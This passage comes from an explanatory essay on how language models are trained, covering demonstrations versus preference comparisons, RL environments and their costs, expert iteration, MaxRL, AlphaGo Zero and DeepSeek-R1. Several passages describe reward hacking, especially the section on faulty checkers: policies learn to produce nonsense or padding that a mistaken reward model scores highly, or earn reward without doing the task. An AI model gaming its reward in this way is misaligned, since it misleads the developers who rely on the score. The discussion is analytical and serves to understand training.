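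This doesn't settle whether comparisons are better value than demonstrations. The people who wrote the references were summarising their own posts for a forum, not trying to write the best summary they could. A fair test would have needed as many paid hours for good demonstrations as for comparisons, which the researchers considered too expensive. The judging took thousands of hours, and training on the judgements could also mislead the model. When the researchers optimised too hard for an early reward model's scores, it eventually gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

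*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat model, makes a similar case for general assistants. Many of the developers at first favoured demonstrations because they give a denser signal, but RL proved effective for its cost. The developers argue that a model trained on demonstrations also learns from the worst ones, and can't write better than the most skilled annotator. Comparisons let people mark down bad answers and reward good ones that they couldn't have written. A model can surpass the people it imitates, as the chess imitator showed, but copying doesn't correct a weakness that most of them share.

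*Llama 2* also cites OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), as showing that instruction fine-tuning combined with RL from human preferences can reduce problems that making models larger doesn't fix by itself. These include factual errors and toxic language.

Developers have since handed much of the judging to programs. They buy RL environments, which are software for a model to act in, such as a copy of a shopping website or a code repository. Each task in an environment has a prompt and a grader that scores the result. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, more than 35 companies have emerged to sell them. A copied website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would come to several million dollars.

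Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered prices from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

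Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, uses this estimate to argue that developers should pay for better ones. The estimate is plausible for long tasks but far too high for short mathematics problems.

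A grader can score any number of attempts, including solutions its author never thought of, while a demonstration records only one. But a reliable grader isn't always cheaper to make. The people Barber and Denain spoke to said it takes many revisions to stop models from earning the reward without doing the task. SFT is more practical where good examples are easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to write. Laboratories also use environments to produce "gold trajectories", examples of success that a person has verified. Barber and Denain give no separate price for these, so their figures can't be used to compare the cost of an expert's reasoning with the cost of a grader.

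### Copying an expert that already exists

Copying takes few examples once a capable expert exists and its solutions suit the learner. Du and colleagues needed only 20 solutions from the reasoning model to raise Qwen2.5-32B to 17.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice its size, scored 11.7% on the same test. Smaller relatives of Qwen2.5-32B, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from the same method, so the learner seems to need considerable ability already.

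Du and colleagues cite a similar result for s1-32B, a model that Muennighoff and others trained on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The model surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Counting only the examples understates the work behind such models, because someone first had to build the model that wrote the solutions.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compares distillation and direct RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. SFT on R1's solutions produced a clearly stronger model than large-scale RL did, so distillation was the better choice for a developer with access to R1. But R1 was a much larger model that had acquired much of its own skill through RL. With direct RL, the smaller model had to find good methods without R1's solutions to learn from.

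Copying and RL also work well in sequence. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* found that SFT on long worked solutions led to higher performance than SFT on short ones and made later RL more effective.

### Search followed by imitation

Distillation can't have produced the first expert, since every teacher that learned by copying needed a teacher of its own. But a model can act as its own expert if it has many attempts and some way to tell which of them succeeded. In expert iteration, the model makes many attempts at each problem, a verifier discards the failures, and SFT trains the model on the rest. The improved model then repeats the process on the same problems or harder ones.

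The search step can reliably find a correct solution to demonstrate even when the model rarely produces one. For each problem, Du and colleagues sampled 512 solutions from the reasoning model and kept a correct one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or 99.4%. At a success rate of 0.1% it is 40%, and at 0.01% only 5%. If practice on other problems raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1%, the search will almost certainly find a solution in the next round. Over several rounds, a model can therefore learn from problems for which the search found no solution at first.

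Everything new comes from the verifier. If a model trained on a random sample of its own answers to the same prompts, without any filtering, the expected change would be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Here π_θ(y) is the probability of answer y, and ∇_θ is the change per small step in each parameter. The pushes towards different answers cancel because the probabilities must always add up to one. Now let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the success rate. Training only on the correct answers gives

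$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, p$$

This is the direction that raises the success rate fastest, so one small step of expert iteration is also a step of policy-gradient RL. After that, the two methods differ. Expert iteration usually takes many steps on the same batch of solutions before sampling again, and it learns nothing directly from failures, whereas GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong attempts.

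The weight each problem gets also depends on how many solutions the developer keeps. Keeping every success gives most weight to easy problems, because they produce more successes. If the developer keeps one solution for each solved problem, the expected step on that problem becomes ∇p/p. A problem with a 1% success rate then gets 50 times as much weight, relative to its own ∇p, as one with a 50% rate.

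If SFT imitated the surviving answers perfectly, the result would match the optimum of the penalised RL objective when β is close to zero. It would also miss answers that the model never samples, but a stronger search can find some of them. In a board game, for example, a program can look ahead through possible replies and choose a move that the network would rarely play on its own. The network then learns to predict that move.

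Developers use looser versions of this loop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after pre-training. In each round, Meta collected new preference and SFT data, some of it sampled from its latest models. Annotators could also edit the response they preferred, which produced an improved demonstration without anyone writing it from scratch.

Some methods need neither a verifier nor a stronger teacher. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) had a model generate synthetic text from a fixed collection of human writing, then used that text to improve the model's own pre-training. The cancellation above doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to answers the model would have given to the same prompts anyway.

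Barber and Denain report that developers include successful RL attempts in mid-training data. The next model learns by next-token prediction what an earlier model found through reward. A strategy that appears in a base model before any RL may therefore have come from RL on its predecessor.

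## Why checking results can beat copying solutions

Recognising a good solution is often much easier than finding one, and expert iteration takes advantage of this. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but a method that solves every Sudoku is far more complicated. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly.

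A simple checker may take less data to learn than a complicated procedure. Take a maze with 100 open cells and four possible directions in each. A full set of directions, one per cell, is one of 4¹⁰⁰ possibilities, so it takes 200 bits to specify. If the rule is to reach the exit, and the exit could be in any of the 100 cells, specifying the goal takes only about 6.6 bits. Someone with a map can then work out all the directions. A learner that knows the goal has to do more computing than one that copies routes, but it needs far fewer examples, because a copier has to see what to do in nearly every cell.

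### Two routes from the same data

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the gap explains RL's advantage by comparing two ways of training on people's choices between pairs of responses. The offline method, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy directly to those choices. The online method first trains a reward model on the choices, then uses it to score new attempts.

In theory, the online route has no advantage. Processing data can't add information about where the data came from, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. The reward model learned about the judges only from their recorded choices. Its score for a new response is an estimate rather than another human judgement, and it can't include anything the model failed to learn from those choices.

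Under ideal conditions, the two routes even lead to the same policy. Offline training can treat the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward, and look for the policy π̂ whose rewards best predict the judges' choices. If the reward model can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, it will settle on the same one, r = log π̂. The simplest version of the RL step maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and its optimum gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). But

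$$e^{\,r(y)} = e^{\log \hat\pi(y)} = \hat\pi(y)$$

If offline training gives three summaries probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are the logarithms of those probabilities, or about −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. The RL step exponentiates the rewards, which returns the original probabilities. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, again assuming perfect optimisation.

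Their experiments contradict this prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same loss for both routes. For the online route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The results are the percentages of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human reference, taken from a later version of the paper by Swamy and colleagues.

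| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online, starting from the offline model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Three natural explanations for the advantage of online training fit the evidence poorly. Both routes used the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, which counts against the idea that online training works better by keeping the model closer to it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, although extra samples might be expected to make optimisation easier even if they add no information, just as a Sudoku with more digits filled in is easier to solve. Online training also improved on the offline model when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so the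 gain does not seem to depend on reward models making better use of varied data.

Reward models generalised better than policies to unfamiliar responses, but they were also better at predicting choices about familiar ones. Generalisation therefore does not fully explain why a reward model should be easier to learn than a policy when both start from the same network and the same data.

Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones. If the judges' standard is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons, and RL then computes a policy that meets it. The online route therefore considers only policies optimal for some simple reward, while the offline route considers every policy the network can represent. The narrower search adds no information but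 makes better use of the data. Offline training would do equally well if it could be restricted to the same policies, but the only known convenient way to do this is to learn the reward first.

Some evidence supports this account. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was about as good as a 6.9-billion-parameter one at picking the best summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The account also predicts that online training will stop helping when writing is no harder than judging. With two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning, online training raised the preference rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.

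The researchers also closed the gap by making the checker more complicated. They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human reference that the model can't see. A perfect checker would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out as the summary. In this test, online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358.

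These tests are suggestive, but two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve, and the ROUGE-L reward model may have learned its task badly. The account also implies that the online advantage should vanish with unlimited data. The advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 points across all dataset sizes tested, possibly because even the largest was too small.

A test suite has an advantage over a learned reward model because it isn't derived from the model's training examples. Each run can therefore provide new information about an attempt. The data processing inequality does not rule out this gain in information, and RL can benefit from both the new results and the simplicity of the check.

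### Finding the useful examples

Checking can also help when the training text contains good worked solutions but far more bare answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this with a parity task, in which the input is a list of +1s and −1s and the answer is their product. For the list +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, a short answer is just −1. A long answer gives the running products +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, the last of which is the answer.

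The long answer is easy to learn because each step multiplies only two numbers. The short answer is extremely hard to learn from examples, since changing any one input flips it and knowing all but one of the inputs doesn't help predict it. A shallow transformer can represent the rule for short answers, but the number of examples it needs to learn that rule is believed to grow exponentially with the length of the list.

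The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on lists of 50 numbers, with long answers making up a quarter of the examples. After almost 13 million examples, a model that always chose its most probable next token did no better than guessing. When it sampled tokens instead, it was right about 62.5% of the time. A quarter of its answers were long, and these were always correct. The rest were guesses that were right half the time, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

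So the model had learned the method that works, but choosing the most probable token hid it. Let p be the proportion of long answers in the data. A long answer always begins with the first number in the list, and a short answer happens to match that number half the time. Once the model has written that number, the chance that it is in the middle of a long answer is

$$\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

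The probability of continuing exceeds 1/2 only when p is above 1/3. When p is 1/4, it is 0.4, so stopping is more likely than continuing, and the model stops after one number.

In a round of expert iteration, the verifier keeps all the long answers and the half of the short ones that are right by luck, so the share of long answers among those kept follows the same formula, 2p/(1 + p). One round raises it from 0.25 to 0.4. The model's most probable answer is now a long one, which is right for every list. Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so even if only one example in 1,000 were long to begin with, nine rounds would be enough to make a long answer the most probable.

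GRPO had the same effect in the experiments, although it rewarded only the final number. Accuracy rose from chance to 100% within a few updates, and the typical answer grew from 1 number to 50. RL could fail if it began too early in pre-training, because the model then learned to write long answers without getting them right. With lists of only 11 or 12 numbers, next-token prediction eventually succeeded without RL.

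Tsilivis and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simpler model made of linear predictors. The proof requires that pre-training last long enough for the model to learn the long answers, and that the verifier check the running products as well as the final one. Long answers can become rarer as the lists grow, but not exponentially rare. Under these conditions, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, and the total number of training steps grows polynomially with the length of the list.

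Similar patterns appeared outside parity. Accuracy at multiplying two 5-digit numbers could rise from about 0% to 100% after the switch to RL. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school word problems, with working shown in only 5% of the examples. With SFT, its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on examples that all showed their working, while RL quickly closed the gap. With further RL, Llama surpassed the comparison model and wrote solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data, perhaps drawing on pre-training.

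In the parity task, RL found out which kind of answer worked, but it didn't invent the running products. A developer who knew that long answers were the useful ones could have selected them in advance, and the model learned quickly from next-token prediction alone when three quarters of the examples were long. Finding out which answers work is still valuable with web text, where nobody has labelled the useful solutions and they may not be the longest. But the worked answers in the parity data were all correct, and the theory doesn't yet cover answers with errors.

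### Reward and likelihood on one scale

Every list in the parity task was equally hard, but real training sets mix easy and hard problems, and the objective determines how much weight each problem gets. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that expected reward and likelihood are the two ends of a single range of objectives.

Likelihood here means the probability p that the model gets a problem right by any route. It isn't the probability of reproducing a particular expert's solution, which is what SFT maximises. Ordinary RL maximises the average of p over the problems, while maximum likelihood maximises the average of log p, which can be written as a sum:

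$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, or 1 minus pass@k. Keeping only the term for k = 1 gives −(1 − p), which increases at the same rate as p, so maximising it is ordinary RL. Keeping the first T terms multiplies the ordinary RL update for each problem by

$$w_T(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

| Success rate | T = 1 (ordinary RL) | T = 16 | T = 64 | All terms (likelihood) |
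|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 14.9 | 47.4 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 15.9 | 62.0 | 1,000 |

Their method, MaxRL, changes the algorithm only slightly. If K of N attempts succeed, ordinary policy-gradient RL adds up the updates from the successes and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K. A single success among 16 attempts therefore counts 16 times as much. On average, this gives exactly the update for T = N, so extra attempts move the objective closer to likelihood as well as reducing noise, which is all they do in ordinary RL. GRPO also gives rare successes extra weight, because it divides by the standard deviation. With large groups, this multiplies the update by about 10 at a success rate of 1%, but also at 99%, where there is little left to learn.

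Image classification is a clean test because the answer is a single label. The probability of being right is therefore the probability of the correct label, which training can maximise directly. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, ordinary RL made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 attempts per image, while MaxRL came close to direct likelihood training when it had enough attempts. In a task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat ordinary RL with 128, and with 16 it beat GRPO with 128.

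MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear when a small language model was trained repeatedly on the same school word problems. GRPO and ordinary RL reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. On two larger models trained on mathematics, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. The models trained with MaxRL also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to reach the same chance of at least one success. MaxRL so far handles only rewards of 0 or 1, and Tajwar and colleagues haven't tested it on models larger than 4 billion parameters.

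### Generalisation and the range of solutions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares how well supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning carry over to unfamiliar conditions. The models played an arithmetic card game called GeneralPoints and navigated from images in a task called V-IRL. The researchers trained them under one set of rules and tested them under another. In the card game, for example, a king might count as 10 in training and 13 in the test. The researchers also changed what the images looked like.

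Models trained with RL coped with new rules and new images, while those trained with SFT tended to keep applying the old rules. In the card game, RL that rewarded only the outcome also made the model better at recognising what was in the image. But the RL runs started from models already trained with SFT, which was still needed to stabilise their output format. The comparison is therefore better evidence for adding RL to SFT than for replacing SFT with RL.

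Later work suggests that the choice of data accounts for part of the difference. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, notes that SFT on solutions from a stronger model can match or beat RL in some settings, and proposes filtering the SFT data to improve generalisation. RL already filters its data to some extent, because GRPO learns nothing from the reward on problems that the model always or never solves. If carefully chosen examples give SFT the same benefit, then "memorising" partly comes from the examples the model has to copy.

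The number of different solutions a model can produce also matters. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 solutions to each problem from several published models, grouped solutions with similar wording, and counted the groups. The figures are averages per problem, for 1.5-billion-parameter models on the AIME mathematics competition and 7-billion-parameter models on the HumanEval programming test.

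| Training | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, wrong | HumanEval, correct | HumanEval, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

RL greatly reduced the variety of wrong solutions, partly because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong solutions to group. It also reduced the variety of correct solutions, except on AIME 2024 when it followed SFT, where the number barely changed. The reduction in correct solutions is more informative because it happened even as accuracy rose. SFT increased the variety of correct solutions in every case shown.

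Matsutani and colleagues found a similar contrast at the level of individual steps. They grouped sentences with similar meanings and ranked the groups by how often each model used them. After RL, usage fell off with rank about 2.5 times as steeply as before, so the model relied more heavily on a few kinds of step. After SFT, it fell off about a third as steeply as before.

The SFT models in this comparison had learned from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL, so their wider range of solutions may come more from a strong teacher than from SFT itself. SFT on one textbook's solutions might well have narrowed the range. Grouping solutions by wording can also count one method as several. Still, the results help explain why developers often use SFT before RL, since imitation can introduce methods that the model rarely used and reward can then remove the ones that fail. Narrowing needn't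 harm generalisation, because a model that keeps one procedure that works under any rules will do better under new rules than a model with dozens of habits tied to the old ones.

### When the checker is wrong

All these advantages depend on the verifier being right. If it isn't, RL optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and may find outputs that score well only because the proxy is mistaken. SFT trains the model to copy any faults in its examples, but doesn't reward it for finding new ones.

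Suppose a model writes good summaries 30% of the time and ordinary bad ones 69.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% are nonsense that happens to contain phrases the reward model likes. The reward model gives 1 to good summaries, 0 to ordinary bad ones and, by mistake, 2 to the nonsense. The formula for the optimum of penalised RL then gives these percentages:

| Type of summary | Before RL | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
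|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 53.6 | 81.7 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary bad | 69.9 | 45.9 | 3.5 | below 0.1 |
| High-scoring nonsense | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.9 | 98.7 |

Optimising harder improves the outputs at first, because most of what the reward model has learned is right. Further optimisation makes them worse, because the language model increasingly produces the rare kind of output that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the decline. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same reversal with their early reward model.

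A network's bias toward simple functions helps it learn a reward, but can also lead it to learn the wrong one. If judges usually choose longer summaries because these leave out less, "longer is better" fits most of their choices and is simpler than their real standard. RL may then train the model to pad every summary. Even an exact verifier can have gaps, since a test suite that tries a function on only three inputs will pass a program that merely stores the three answers.

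### A checker learned from demonstrations

Tasks such as writing poetry have plenty of good examples but no answer key. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the examples to learn a reward, then trains the policy on that reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and the method RARO apply this idea to reasoning. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, designed RARO for demonstrations that contain the expert's final answer but not the reasoning behind it.

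RARO trains a single language model to play two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer beside the expert's, without being told which is which, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and the policy gets 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both get a partial reward for a tie. GRPO trains both roles together, so the critic improves at spotting weak answers as the policy learns to write more convincing ones.

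The size of the tie reward determines how confident the critic should be before it picks an answer. At 0.55, one of the values Cai and colleagues tested, it should pick one only if it is more than 55% confident. If it can't tell the answers apart, it earns more by declaring a tie than by guessing, which earns 0.5 on average. Without ties, a critic facing an excellent policy would have to guess, and the policy would receive random rewards. The critic also continues to train on answers from earlier in training, so that it can still detect old weaknesses.

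The researchers tested RARO on a version of Countdown in which the model combines four whole numbers to make 24, on math problems from the DeepMath collection, and on writing poems. GPT-5 compared the poems with the experts' poems. All figures are percentages.

| Further training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Preferred to the expert's poem, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
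| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT on expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RL with a true verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | not applicable |

On Countdown, RARO models learned to try a combination, check the total and go back if it was too high. Their accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. The comparison somewhat disadvantages SFT, because the expert answers contained no reasoning to copy. Training on the expert answers together with explanations that the original model wrote for them gave only 12.5% on Countdown, but 48.6% on DeepMath.

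The shortfall against a true verifier is about what the generation-verification gap would predict. It was 3.3 points on Countdown, where checking takes a few sums, and 8.7 on DeepMath, where the critic may have to solve the problem to tell which of two different answers came from the expert. On DeepMath, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with the full method but only 35.9%, about the same as with SFT, when the critic had to decide without reasoning first.

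The critic is still a proxy, and the policy earns its reward by fooling it. Continual retraining means the critic can learn to detect new tricks, which a fixed reward model can't do, but the policy will still be rewarded for any trick the critic can't detect. The demonstrations also set the target. If training reaches its ideal equilibrium, the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the expert's, and the reward doesn't favour better answers.

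## Reward learning without expert demonstrations

RARO learns from expert demonstrations without an answer key. Go allows the opposite test, in which a program learns from clear wins and losses without expert demonstrations, because DeepMind trained versions of its Go program both with and without human games.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. Its developers first trained it to copy the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself and learn from the results (Quanta Magazine, 2017). The version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

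AlphaGo Zero skipped the copying. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random parameters, which placed stones at random, and trained it only on games against itself. For any position, the network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A search then looks ahead through possible continuations, and at each step it explores the move a with the highest value of

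$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Q is the average result the search has estimated for the move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has explored it, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has explored 100 continuations. The network's top move has a probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average result of 0.2, so it scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 10/61, or 0.28. Another move has a probability of only 0.05 and 2 visits, but an average result of 0.5. It scores 0.5 + 0.05 × 10/3, or 0.67, so the search explores it next. If its results stay good, it will end up with most of the visits despite the low probability the network gave it.

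Training then moves the network towards what the search found. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where z is the actual result of the game, v the network's estimate of it, π(a) the search's probability for each move, based on its visits, and p(a) the network's. The second term is the loss from next-token prediction, with the search in the place of the human author. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates a stronger version of itself, as in expert iteration. To keep the search from ignoring moves that the network dislikes, the researchers mixed random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25%.

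A first version trained for three days on 4.9 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and, at the end of training, beat it 100–0 in a match. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, 89–11. Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from human games first | Rating |
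|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When the researchers trained the old and new designs on the same set of games, each of two design changes added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and training algorithm but started from human games. It also used some handcrafted features, so even the remaining gap of 327 points may not come from the human games. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games clearly didn't limit it to human level. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that Go programs don't need human games than that human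 games do harm.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. These errors come from the table of results; a sentence in the manuscript reverses them. Self-play therefore produced a network that was better at judging which positions win, even though it was worse at predicting what professionals would play.

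Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero learned much of what human players know, including standard corner sequences that professionals use. It later favored variations that nobody had known. But it took a long time to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn them almost at once, presumably because someone explains them.

### What Go supplies

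AlphaGo Zero had no human games, but it had the rules of Go, which its search needs to work out the position after each move. Silver and colleagues list the other knowledge they built in, such as a way of scoring finished games and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. They think the method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the full state of the game. A program that negotiates contracts would have no comparable rules for computing the other side's reply.

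Go is also easy to simulate. The search ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the searches for 4.9 million games would have taken about 12 years if run one after another. They fitted into three days because the games could run in parallel and losing a game did no harm.

The reward is informative from the first game because every finished game has a winner, even when both players choose moves at random, and a copy of the program is always a well-matched opponent. An untrained language model, by contrast, would almost never be rewarded for a correct answer. With a vocabulary the size of Instella's, choosing tokens at random would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 2 × 10¹⁵ attempts.

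### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

For this reason, no one expects a language model to learn mathematics through RL from random parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied RL without first doing SFT. The resulting model was named DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The researchers prompted the model to reason before answering, without advising it on how to reason. They gave equal weight to rewards for correctness and format. A program checked each result against a known answer or, for code, a set of tests, and the format reward was for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale RL.

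Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was very light (β = 0.001), and the latest model replaced the reference every 400 steps. The final model was therefore free to differ greatly from the pre-trained one.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. On the hardest of five levels in the MATH collection, it rose from about 55% to about 90%. The solutions grew longer throughout training, and words such as "check", "mistake" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

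The authors present this last change as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. But at step 8,200 they had doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from about 33,000 tokens to about 66,000, and they report that accuracy and length both jumped at that point. The higher limit may explain part of the late rise in "wait", since a model can only go back over its work if it has tokens left. The other words increased earlier and more gradually, so the higher limit doesn't account for their rise.

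Guo and colleagues left out human reasoning for several reasons. Collecting many worked solutions is expensive, and people's thinking habits may bias a model that copies them. A model that has to reproduce human solutions is also less likely to find better ones. Human solutions often omit steps such as checking and reflection, a gap that Du and colleagues tried to fill by asking volunteers to record their thinking. These are reasonable arguments, but Guo and colleagues did not run the obvious control, repeating all of R1-Zero's training from a model that had first learned from human solutions.

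### The return of starter examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. The base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and the reward did not discourage switching, since a correct answer scored the same whatever language the reasoning was in. R1-Zero was also weak at tasks without checkable answers, such as writing and open-ended questions.

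For R1, the model they released for general use, Guo and colleagues therefore began with SFT on a few thousand starter examples, called cold-start data. They sampled several solutions to each problem from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The humans largely contributed to how the solutions were presented. Guo and colleagues describe their motive as "primarily product-driven" and note that R1-Zero tended to write "we", where R1 more often writes "I".

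After the starter examples, R1 went through RL, a second and much larger round of SFT, and a final round of RL. The percentages below compare R1-Zero with R1 at the beginning and end of that process.

| Test | R1-Zero | After starter examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
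| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

R1's long training process brought almost no improvement over R1-Zero on mathematics and science, and R1 scored lower on two of the three tests. R1 improved much more at following instructions and giving answers that judges prefer. Its training also included more varied data and extra rewards, so these gains and losses can't be attributed entirely to the starter examples.

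The few thousand starter examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, closing more than two thirds of the gap to R1-Zero's score. But those examples existed only because RL had already produced R1-Zero.

To stop the model from mixing languages, the researchers added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Making reasoning readable may therefore slightly reduce performance. Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond what human conventions allow, though they don't test this.

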